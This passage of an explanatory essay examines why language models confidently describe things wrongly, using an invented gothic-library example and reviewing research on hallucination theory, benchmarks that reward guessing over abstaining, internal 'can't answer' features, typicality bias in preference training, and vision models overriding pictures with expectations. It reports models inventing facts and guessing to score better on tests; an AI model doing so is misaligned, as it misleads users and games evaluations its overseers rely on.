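The prediction fits the broad pattern of what models get right. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature*), contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries, which all appear many times in training text and which models rarely get wrong. This is weak support, because most theories would predict that models do better on facts that appear more often in training text. The theorem is distinctive because it gives a number, and testing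 that number on a commercial model would require counting the facts in its training text.

### A birthday has no pattern, but a library does

The theorem assumes that every possible answer to a question is equally likely to be right, and that knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with any other. Birthdays come close to meeting these assumptions. Architectural style doesn't, because it depends on date, country, material and the kind of institution, and a model can learn all of those connections.

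The number of possible answers matters even more. The toy distribution has four styles, so each library has three wrong answers. The second term of the theorem is then 2/3, or 67 points, and the theorem guarantees errors only if the singleton rate is higher than that. The 2024 version is even weaker, because its corresponding term is 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, which is already 82 points for birthdays.

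Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, which applies even when there are only two options. But it depends on the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any model of a given design could achieve, whatever its training. That minimum error would be zero for a design with enough capacity to store the style of every library, so the theorem doesn't show that a model will err merely because it lacks the fact.

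The basic idea still carries over, and the invented figures give a sense of how large the effect could be. Suppose 20% of prompts about libraries concern buildings the model has never read about. If it knows only that they are college libraries and picks styles in proportion to the toy table, it is wrong on 70% of these prompts, or 14% of all prompts. If the prompts also mention the 1960s and the model uses this fully, it is wrong on about 29% of the unfamiliar ones, or 6% overall. For birthdays, which have no such pattern to improve the guesses, the overall figure would be 20%.

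Other details in a description of the library, such as the architect's name, the opening year and the donor's name, are more like birthdays. Each has many possible wrong answers, and the rest of the description gives few clues to the right one. Kalai and colleagues count a longer text as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a full paragraph about an unfamiliar library would almost certainly be an error. If ignorance is the cause, the architect's name should be wrong more often than the style.

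The argument also applies only to details that are rare in the training text. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a base model to get facts wrong when those facts tend to appear more than once. They give the titles of academic papers as an example, since even an uncited paper usually appears on several websites. Models do invent titles, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity could be one reason. A university library built in 1968 is probably mentioned in several places too, such as the university's website, a guidebook and the architect's obituary. In that case the singleton argument doesn't explain the error, and the model may have stored the fact badly or failed to retrieve it.

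This explanation also does little to account for case (c), in which the prompt supplies the facts. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument for why a model must contradict a document it has been given, because comparing the answer with the document would expose the mistake. The 2025 paper covers some errors of this kind, but it attributes them to poor models rather than missing facts. Its example is the trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model has only the words "out of" to decide between "her mind" and "his mind". Over the two prompts, it must be wrong at least half the time. Overshadowing has a similar effect, although a modern model does have access to the word "1968".

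### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, and it partly does. Kalai and colleagues think progress is slower than it could be because of how developers evaluate models.

Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If the model's best guess has a probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher whenever q is above zero. For the unfamiliar library, "gothic" would earn 0.4 points on average.

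Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up details. The *Nature* version of their paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy would put the less reliable model first.

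The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the guessing it explains. Benchmark scores affect a model only indirectly, by influencing which training methods and which models a developer keeps. The papers' claim that this pressure favours guessing is an inference, not a measurement. Developers also have reasons to reduce made-up answers, since customers complain about them.

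One result in the *Nature* version suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in some runs the instructions offered credit for abstaining. The models abstained more often as the credit went up. But when abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the points for a right answer, all four would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A test-taker who was guessing only because guessing paid, and who knew the odds, would have stopped. These models either overestimated their chances or had a habit of answering that the instructions didn't fully override. (Years of training on tests that reward guessing could have caused that habit, so the result doesn't refute the argument.)

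#### The student without shame

Scott Alexander made the argument plainly in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He dislikes the word "hallucination" because it makes the errors seem alien, when most people have made similar guesses in an exam.

At school, Alexander guessed on multiple-choice questions but not on questions that needed a written answer, even though a guess could have earned points there too. He puts the chance that Thomas Edison is the answer to a "who invented" question in American history at about 10%, and thinks "John Smith" might be the right answer to a question about a person once in 10,000 times. He then writes a mock essay in which Edison invents the cotton gin in 1910, with a historian named John Smith as the source. People rarely hand in such essays because they would be embarrassed, but a model has no embarrassment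 to stop it. Alexander therefore asks why models sometimes *don't* make things up, and answers that companies train them out of it after pretraining.

Edison is a good analogy for gothic stone. His is the name most often associated with American inventions, and a student who knows nothing else about the cotton gin has no better answer.

Alexander's claim that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones is true of the benchmarks but too simple for pretraining. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On the toy distribution, a model that put 97% on "gothic" and 1% on each of the other three styles would have an average penalty of about 2.8, while a model that gave the true proportions would have a penalty of about 1.3. Pretraining therefore punishes overconfidence quite severely and rewards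 accurate probabilities. The false statement appears when the program has to turn those probabilities into one word, because "gothic" looks the same on the page whether its probability was 40% or 99%.

Alexander also believes that the model knows how poor its guess is. He bases this on reports that features linked to deception are active when a model makes things up. Those reports also bear on whether the model is lying.

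### Why the guess is a stereotype

Ignorance explains why the model gets the library wrong, but not yet why it gets it wrong in this particular way. The toy distribution does. Here is how three strategies would do on the 100 libraries:

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers that are "gothic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "gothic" | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Pick styles in proportion | 30 | 70 | 24 |
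| Always answer "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that always answers "gothic" makes all its errors in the same direction. It labels thirty classical libraries, twenty modern ones and ten others as gothic, and it never labels a gothic library as anything else. Midjourney's labels in the study by Ploennigs and Berger were lopsided in the same way. If a model instead picks styles in proportion to how common they are, only about a third of its errors are "gothic".

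A benchmark that counts right answers would rank the strategies in the same order as the table. A model therefore scores better if it guesses, and best if it guesses the stereotype every time. This could make the stereotype more common after post-training, even if the people doing the training did not prefer stereotyped answers.

When no answer stands out, the model's guesses vary, as they did for Kalai's birthday. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an intermediate case, in which the model weakly preferred one answer. When completing a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the small Google model gave basketball a probability of 72.8%. For Michael Batkin, a made-up name, its first choice was golf, at only 12.1%. A program that always took the first choice would still write "golf" every time, and the reader couldn't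 tell how weak the preference was.

When there are more possible answers, the model can invent one that fits the type. Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and all three got it wrong. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", but the real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". The model had learned roughly what such a title looks like, as well as the field and the university, but not the title itself.

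Overshadowing would also produce errors that all lean towards the common case, so the lean doesn't separate the two explanations. We can tell them apart by adding the library's date to the prompt. If the model says "gothic" when the prompt contains only a name, it may be guessing well with little information. But a good guesser who knew that the library was built in 1968 would usually say "modern". If the model still says "gothic" when the prompt includes the date, it is guessing badly, and ignorance of the building doesn't explain why.

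### What decides between guessing and abstaining

Assistants sometimes admit that they don't know, so something inside them must determine whether they admit it or guess. Anthropic researchers looked for this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, in a study published on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They studied features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that researchers have matched to a concept or function. For a single answer, they drew a graph showing which features strengthened or weakened which others.

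Michael Batkin is an invented person. When Haiku ran without a conversation format, like a base model, it completed a sentence about his sport with "pickleball". When a user asked the assistant the same thing, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. The conversation format activated them whatever the question was about, so abstaining appears to be the assistant's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them, and these too seemed to be on by default whenever a name appeared. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed both groups, and the model answered "Basketball". On this account, the model abstains unless the name is familiar.

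To test this, the researchers changed the strength of the features by hand. When they turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

They then looked at a mistake the model made without any interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't name one. For Karpathy, some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. They infer that the model recognised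 Karpathy's name and answered as if it also had the title of one of his papers.

Naming a famous paper for Karpathy is the same kind of guess as naming gothic stone for the library. The circuit also gives us a way to predict when the model is most likely to guess about a library. If the whole institution is obscure, the model shouldn't recognize the name, so it should decline to answer, which is its default. If the building is famous, the model probably knows its style. The risk is highest for a little-known library at a famous university, because the university's name could switch off the default even though the model has no information about the building. This is a prediction from the account by Anthropic's researchers rather than a finding, since they didn't test buildings.

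The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, and some changes didn't do what the account predicts. For example, turning up the "unfamiliar name" features for Michael Jordan wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that the method often failed, and that they chose examples on which it worked. It is unclear whether the features track which facts the model has learned or only give a plausible estimate based on how familiar a name is.

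#### The same signal in other models

Work on other models makes the general picture more believable. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had already found directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name. A direction is a particular combination of the numbers inside a model, which researchers can increase or decrease together. By adjusting those numbers, the team could make a model refuse to answer questions about people and things it recognised, or invent facts about ones it didn't.

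Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, looked for a similar direction in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. They wrote questions about real and invented things in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and illnesses, and recorded the activity in a middle layer just before the model produced the first word of its answer. They took the direction to be the difference between the average activity for real things and the average for invented ones. A simple classifier trained on the celebrity questions could tell real proteins from invented ones at least 99% of the time, though results from the medical and airport questions transferred less well.

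The signal seems to depend on the model having to retrieve a fact, not just on the name being unfamiliar. A classifier trained on questions that needed no knowledge of the person, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is, did little better than chance on the original questions.

Pushing the model along the direction changed its answers. Asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist, the unaltered model listed headaches, facial pain, and numbness and weakness in the arms or legs. These are typical symptoms of neurological illness, as one would expect if the model was filling in details from the category. The model output that there was no such disorder when pushed towards retrieval, and made up different symptoms, such as a gradual loss of motor function, when pushed the other way.

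Moderate pushes towards retrieval reduced inventions in most categories and left answers about real things largely intact. Only extreme pushes seemed to make the model forget real things. Ardoin and colleagues conclude that factual answers are more robust than invented ones. This would make sense if a learned fact strongly supports one answer, while a guess rests on a weak preference among many.

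They also found that the activity just before the first word of the answer worked best for detecting and changing confabulations. They take this as evidence that confabulation is mainly a reaction to the question, and that the rest of the answer follows from that reaction. In the library example, the model may already have been committed to guessing before it wrote "gothic" or any other word that made pointed arches more likely.

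This experiment also has limits. The researchers had another language model judge the answers, and it agreed with human judges 95% of the time. Strong pushes made some answers incoherent. The apparent single direction may combine several things, such as an unknown topic and a tendency to be creative. Results were similar with two Qwen models and a Falcon model, but all of these are small. Because the unknown things were invented, no model could have learned anything about them, so the experiment can't show what happens with a real library whose style the model has stored but can't easily retrieve.

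A small, preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows that abstaining doesn't always mean a fact is missing. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally simplifies the square root of 27 correctly to 3√3. When instructed to be a preschool student, it replied that it didn't know. The role had strengthened an "I don't know" feature even though the model could work out the answer. So neither a refusal to describe the library nor a confident "gothic" proves whether the assistant learned the library's style.

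## Third explanation: training on human preferences favours the typical

Even before it is trained as an assistant, a model can write "gothic" because a fact is crowded out or missing. The third explanation is that post-training may strengthen this tendency. If human raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, training on their ratings would make the model describe gothic stone even more often than its training text does.

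### From ratings to a reward

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. If the two scores are r₁ and r₂, the standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers the first answer is

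1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of about 0.41 gives 60%.

Next, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty has a known form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

(The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", since the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%.)

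When β is small, this turns mild preferences into strong ones. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the first. With β at 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the ideal trained model would give the first answer about 58 times as often as the second.

### The typicality-bias model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, added typicality to this picture. (They are a different team from the one that studied overshadowing.) They point to findings in psychology that people like things they have met before, and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They therefore split the reward into two parts:

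r = true quality + α log p

Here p is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

new probability ∝ p^γ × e^(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If raters have no such bias, α is 0 and γ is 1, so answers of equal quality keep their original proportions. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them. This is what it does to the toy distribution when all four styles have the same quality:

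| Style | Original (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gothic | 40% | 53% | 72% |
| Classical | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| Modern | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Other | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |

For γ = 2, for example, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. They add up to 0.30, so the largest is 0.16/0.30, or 53%, of the total. A power of 2 means α equals β, and a power of 4 means α is three times β.

The assumption of equal quality is natural for fiction, where a gothic library and a concrete one can suit the story equally well. In a factual description only one of them is right, but a rater who doesn't look up the building can't tell which, so accuracy may not affect the ratings. A rater who knows the right answer can reverse the effect. "Gothic" starts out twice as likely as "modern", so "modern", the right answer, becomes the more likely of the two once its advantage in true quality exceeds (α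 + β) log 2.

### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability. Estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, raters found it more helpful about 59% of the time instead of 50%.

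They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. This check is weaker because the two answers in a pair could also differ in correctness. In one of the four datasets, the ratings came from GPT-4, not people.

Even with answers matched on correctness, some of the measured α may reflect a preference for good writing. A clear, grammatical answer is more probable under a base model than a clumsy one, and raters have good reason to find it more helpful.

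γ is also hard to calculate from these numbers. The formula uses the probability of the whole answer, but α was estimated from the average log-probability per token, so for a 100-token answer the α in the formula should be 100 times smaller. With β at 0.1 again, an α of 0.57 would give a power of 6.7 for a one-token answer, raising "Gothic" from 40% to 87%, but a power of about 1.06 for a 100-token answer, raising it only to 41%. The HelpSteer result supports the direction of the effect, but the powers of 2 and 4 in the table are illustrative and were not measured.

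### Stories, poems and jokes

Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for the loss of variety after training, because the output collapses towards the most common answer, or mode. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye", three attempts all began with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed left cold. In all three, the person left behind was called Liam.

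Their remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with its probability. The same opening then led to an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

The reasoning is that a collapsed model still gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes with probabilities, it is a varied list. The paper proves that such a list could reproduce the base model's distribution, but experiments are needed to show whether a given model writes a list like that.

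The researchers ran the method on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 responses per prompt. They measured diversity by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracting the average similarity from 1, so 100% is the maximum. Here are the scores for two of the models:

| Task and model | One answer at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
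|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, GPT-4.1 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 15.2% |
| Poems, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.2% | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| Stories, GPT-4.1 | 19.0% | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| Stories, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 26.4% | 32.4% |
| Jokes, GPT-4.1 | 27.0% | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Jokes, Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.4% | 51.2% | 60.2% |

The team also recruited 90 people to rate pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The averages rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. Asking for a list without probabilities already brought the jokes to 2.93, so the probabilities added little. For stories, a plain list raised the average only to 2.76.

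The paper describes quality as comparable, but this depends on the model. As scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the quality of GPT-4.1's stories fell from 59.7 to 54.5 with the basic version of the method, while the quality of Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at about 66.

Others have had less success with verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original prompt with a simple request for all the answers at once, on questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 77.6%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

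Where the method works, it shows that much of the variety can still be recovered after post-training. That would be equally true if something other than the raters had caused the collapse, so the method's success isn't specific evidence for typicality bias.

#### Which stage of training narrows the output

One experiment in the paper gives more direct evidence about the cause. It used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. On the poem task, the base model's diversity was 45.4%. It fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's or programs' choices between answers without a separate reward model.

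Each stage roughly halved the diversity, so the larger fall in percentage points came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. Typicality bias in the comparisons can't explain that fall, because this stage doesn't use comparisons. But the example answers may be conventional, and the people who wrote or selected them may have shared the raters' taste.

Other work disagrees about the first stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning has no inherent tendency to increase or reduce variety. Some models start out more varied than the text they are supposed to match and others less, and fine-tuning can bring both closer to it. The effect of this stage therefore seems to depend on the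 model and the examples, while the evidence that preference training reduces variety is more consistent.

Particular training examples can have a large effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurring combination of the name Elias and a lighthouse in one open model's stories to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A few thousand stories about gothic colleges could presumably make the library recur in the same way, even if no rater preferred such stories.

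### The same answers from different models

If post-training pushes every model towards the typical, different models should write similar things. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, produced the same ten or so words, starting with "Empower Your Journey".

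Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In their chart, the answers appeared to fall into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and 750 answers. "River" appeared in 80.5% of the answers and "weaver" in 13.6%, with a sculptor and a pickpocket both more common than the weaver. One image dominated, followed by a long tail of rarer ones. "Time" was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

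Their more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to be less alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither team collected answers from people, and if a few hundred people were asked for a metaphor about time, many might well mention a river too.

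The sameness also doesn't show that raters caused it, since the models learned from much of the same public text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data pipelines or training on machine-written text may be responsible. The way tokens are picked may also contribute. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that common methods of picking them suit prompts with a single correct answer, and so return mostly conventional results.

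### What Wikipedia editors have noticed

Volunteers who remove undisclosed machine-written text from Wikipedia have described a similar pattern in factual writing. According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, language models tend to replace specific, unusual facts with generic praise. For example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry". The editors attribute this to statistics, since praise is common in text about famous people and any particular invention is rarely mentioned, and to later training towards prose that most people find acceptable.

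The page also quotes real edits. According to one from 2024, a fish from Lake Malawi has no specific conservation assessment, but the health of the lake's ecosystem is crucial to its survival. The claim about the ecosystem would fit almost any fish in the lake. The generic text seems to fill a gap, as the second explanation would predict, rather than replace a known fact.

This evidence is observational. FlowingData's *signs of ai writing on wikipedia* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the page, which described patterns "observed over many thousands of instances". But editors mostly see text that has already aroused suspicion, and they can't compare it with what the same model would have written before post-training. The page warns readers not to rely too much on their ability to recognise machine-written text.

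The praise "titan of industry" is vaguer than the fact it replaces and hard to prove wrong, whereas the gothic library's "pointed arches" are a specific claim that a photograph can disprove.

### Can preference training start the error?

On the typicality model, preference training does not change which word is most probable. It raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which changes the gaps between them but not their order. If "gothic" is the most probable style after post-training, it was also the most probable in the base model, and a program that always picked the most probable style would write "gothic" for every college library before and after post-training. The bias affects the output only when the program sometimes picks less probable words, as most chatbots do. This account fits the leakage tests, in which base models already showed most of the effect and tuned models showed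 somewhat more.

Sharpening doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate either, but it can make its mistakes more alike. In the toy example, a program that picks styles in proportion to their probabilities gets 30 of the 100 libraries right. It would get 33 right at a power of 2 and 37 at a power of 4. But the number of libraries it wrongly calls gothic would rise from 24 to 32 and then to 43, and at a power of 4 it would describe a modern library correctly only 5% of the time, down from 20%.

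Sameness can therefore be harmless or even useful, and we can't tell from a low diversity score whether the repeated answer is true. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that models' book reviews and computer code were both less varied than they should be, but for code this meant the models wrote efficient programs more often. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe a similar trade-off for temperature, where raising it makes text less repetitive but introduces more errors.

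#### A taste for confident detail

Raters may also encourage invented details because they look helpful, which has little to do with typicality. A rater who doesn't check may prefer a paragraph about leaded windows to an admission that the model has no information about the building. By the earlier arithmetic, if the two started out equally likely, a 60% preference for the paragraph could make it 58 times as likely as the admission. The effect would be much like that of benchmarks that reward guessing.

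Some indirect evidence suggests that raters care about detail. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) analysed 658 written explanations from people who had rated answers as either text or audio. Those who rated text used the word "detail" more often. This suggests that they paid attention to how specific an answer was, but not that they rewarded false details.

A preference for detail would favour any specific description over "I don't know", including an invented description of concrete and glass, whereas typicality bias would favour gothic stone over concrete even when both descriptions are equally detailed.

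Replacing human raters with programs wouldn't obviously remove either pressure. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that models used as judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge. If so, any preference a judge has for predictable text would come mostly from pretraining.

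#### When the prompt gives the date

Sharpening could even help for a library from the 1960s. With the invented figures for that decade, a base model that made full use of the date would write "modern" 83% of the time. Sharpening with a power of 2 would raise this to 98% and lower "gothic" from 8% to 1%.

But if the association with university libraries had already overridden the date, "gothic" would still be the most probable style, and the same training would make that wrong answer more common. So preference training could correct the description of the concrete library or make it worse, depending on how well the base model had used the facts in the prompt.

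## Is the right fact available when the wrong description comes out?

A model might call the concrete library gothic because it never learned the building's style, in which case telling it the style should correct the error. But if a common association overrides the fact, the model should sometimes still make the error after being given the fact. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with pictures. A photograph of a concrete façade supplies the fact directly, so it doesn't matter whether the model ever read about the building.

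### Pictures that contradict expectations

An ordinary photograph is a poor test because a model that reports four legs on a dog may have counted them or may just have learned that dogs have four. Researchers therefore use counterfactual images, which are altered to contradict what is usually true of their subject.

For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of 91 animals, each with an extra leg. OpenAI's o4-mini listed well-known animals, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew them from the side and then added a leg, and the researchers kept only pictures in which the extra leg was clear. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo. Gemini had a similar weakness to the one being tested, and often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five. The researchers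 then asked five vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17%, and 2% on questions about legs. About 76% of their answers to the altered pictures would have been right for the usual version of the subject. The 17% average overstates how well they did, because one of the seven tasks was a set of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Without that task the average is 11%.

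Some of these tasks are hard for people too, and participants under time pressure scored from about 45% to 96%. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made the task easier by keeping most of the counts small and the altered parts fully visible. Each of their 554 altered pictures differs from an ordinary version only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. The majority answer of 25 people, who saw each picture for a few seconds, was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures, but a majority vote hides individual mistakes.

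The 16 models tested averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, behind two smaller models that anyone can download.

Describing a library involves much more than counting. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents PriVE-Bench, a test that also covers missing parts, logos, the colours of common objects and brain scans. It sorts answers into correct, biased (matching what is usually true) and other, which distinguishes models that rely on learned associations from models that make other kinds of error. Averaged over eight models, 38% of the answers about altered pictures were correct, 59% were biased and less than 4% were other.

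| Study | Correct, ordinary pictures | Correct, altered pictures | Usual answer, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, 5 models | 100% | 17.05% | 75.7% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| Sun and colleagues, 8 models | 74.5% | 37.6% | 58.8% |

The PriVE-Bench figure is probably higher than the rate of biased answers in everyday use, because the prompts mentioned the usual case before the question about the picture.

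### Poor vision or unused evidence

All of this looks like case (c), in which the input contains the fact and the model contradicts it. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that if the models were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers would vary widely, but 77% of the wrong answers were the usual count.

That argument isn't quite enough, because a model that can't make out the fifth leg is in much the same position as one that never learned the library's style. For both, the best guess is the usual answer. If one dog picture in 1,000 shows five legs, and what the model makes out is 20 times as likely with five legs as with four, the odds are still 999 to 20 in favour of four, or about 50 to 1. Even an ideal reasoner with imperfect vision would answer "four" and be wrong about the altered picture.

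The expectation about libraries is much weaker. In the toy distribution, gothic is only twice as likely as modern, so equally strong evidence of bare concrete would make modern ten times as likely as gothic. The CounterCount results for different subjects fit this reasoning. On altered pictures of bugs, the models were right 20% of the time and gave the usual count 73% of the time. On housing, the category closest to a library, they were right 82% of the time and gave the usual count 9% of the time, presumably because houses vary more than insects.

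Models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when the alteration removed a part, against 22% to 36% when it added one. This is less encouraging for the library example, because a concrete library resembles a picture with a part removed. It lacks the arches and tracery that a model might expect.

Vo and colleagues tested whether the visual evidence gets into the model by training a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. The classifier gave the right number of legs 95% of the time. The encoders therefore seem to preserve the information, although a classifier built for one purpose may pick up information that the language model can't use.

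It is more telling that the models improved when researchers took information away. Removing the background raised the average accuracy in Vo and colleagues' tests from 17% to 38%, and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. In CounterCount, blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Neither change made the parts themselves any clearer, so the surroundings must have been doing some harm, probably by making the subject easy to recognise. (A sharp patch in a blurred picture also shows the model where to look, which could explain some of the second gain.)

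Alzahrani and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. In one Qwen model, the parts to be counted received 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Strengthening the attention to those parts raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models, which supports the idea that models fail to use some of the evidence they have. But unused evidence of this kind accounts for only a small part of the problem. The gap between ordinary and altered pictures was 42 points, and the 3.3-point gain came from picking the best of 12 settings for each model.

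Warning the models that some images were altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, raised the average only slightly, to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason at length before answering also helped modestly, adding 3.8 points.

Close-ups don't help every model, which suggests that poor vision isn't the whole problem. Sun and colleagues tested this with PriVE-Tools, which adds crops, enlarged panels, boxes or outlines to the same questions. The researchers prepared these views themselves, so the models didn't have to work out where to look. Enlarged panels raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, and crops raised GPT-5's by 4.5. For the six open models, the better of these two views changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. In one open model, crops reduced both biased and correct answers and increased unclear ones.

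An expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or lines per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. They invented the grids, so the models could not have learned about them in training. The models were still right about only 22% of the cells that broke the pattern, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. A model might therefore describe the concrete library as gothic because the neighbouring buildings in the photograph are.

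### When the picture outweighs stored knowledge

Models do not always favour what they have learned. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, tested two models with pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. Given only the words "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% and Gemma 3 gave it almost 100%. With the picture added, both models gave "sun" a higher probability than "moon". Across more than 430 examples per model, the common-sense word was more probable than the word matching the picture only about a quarter of the time.

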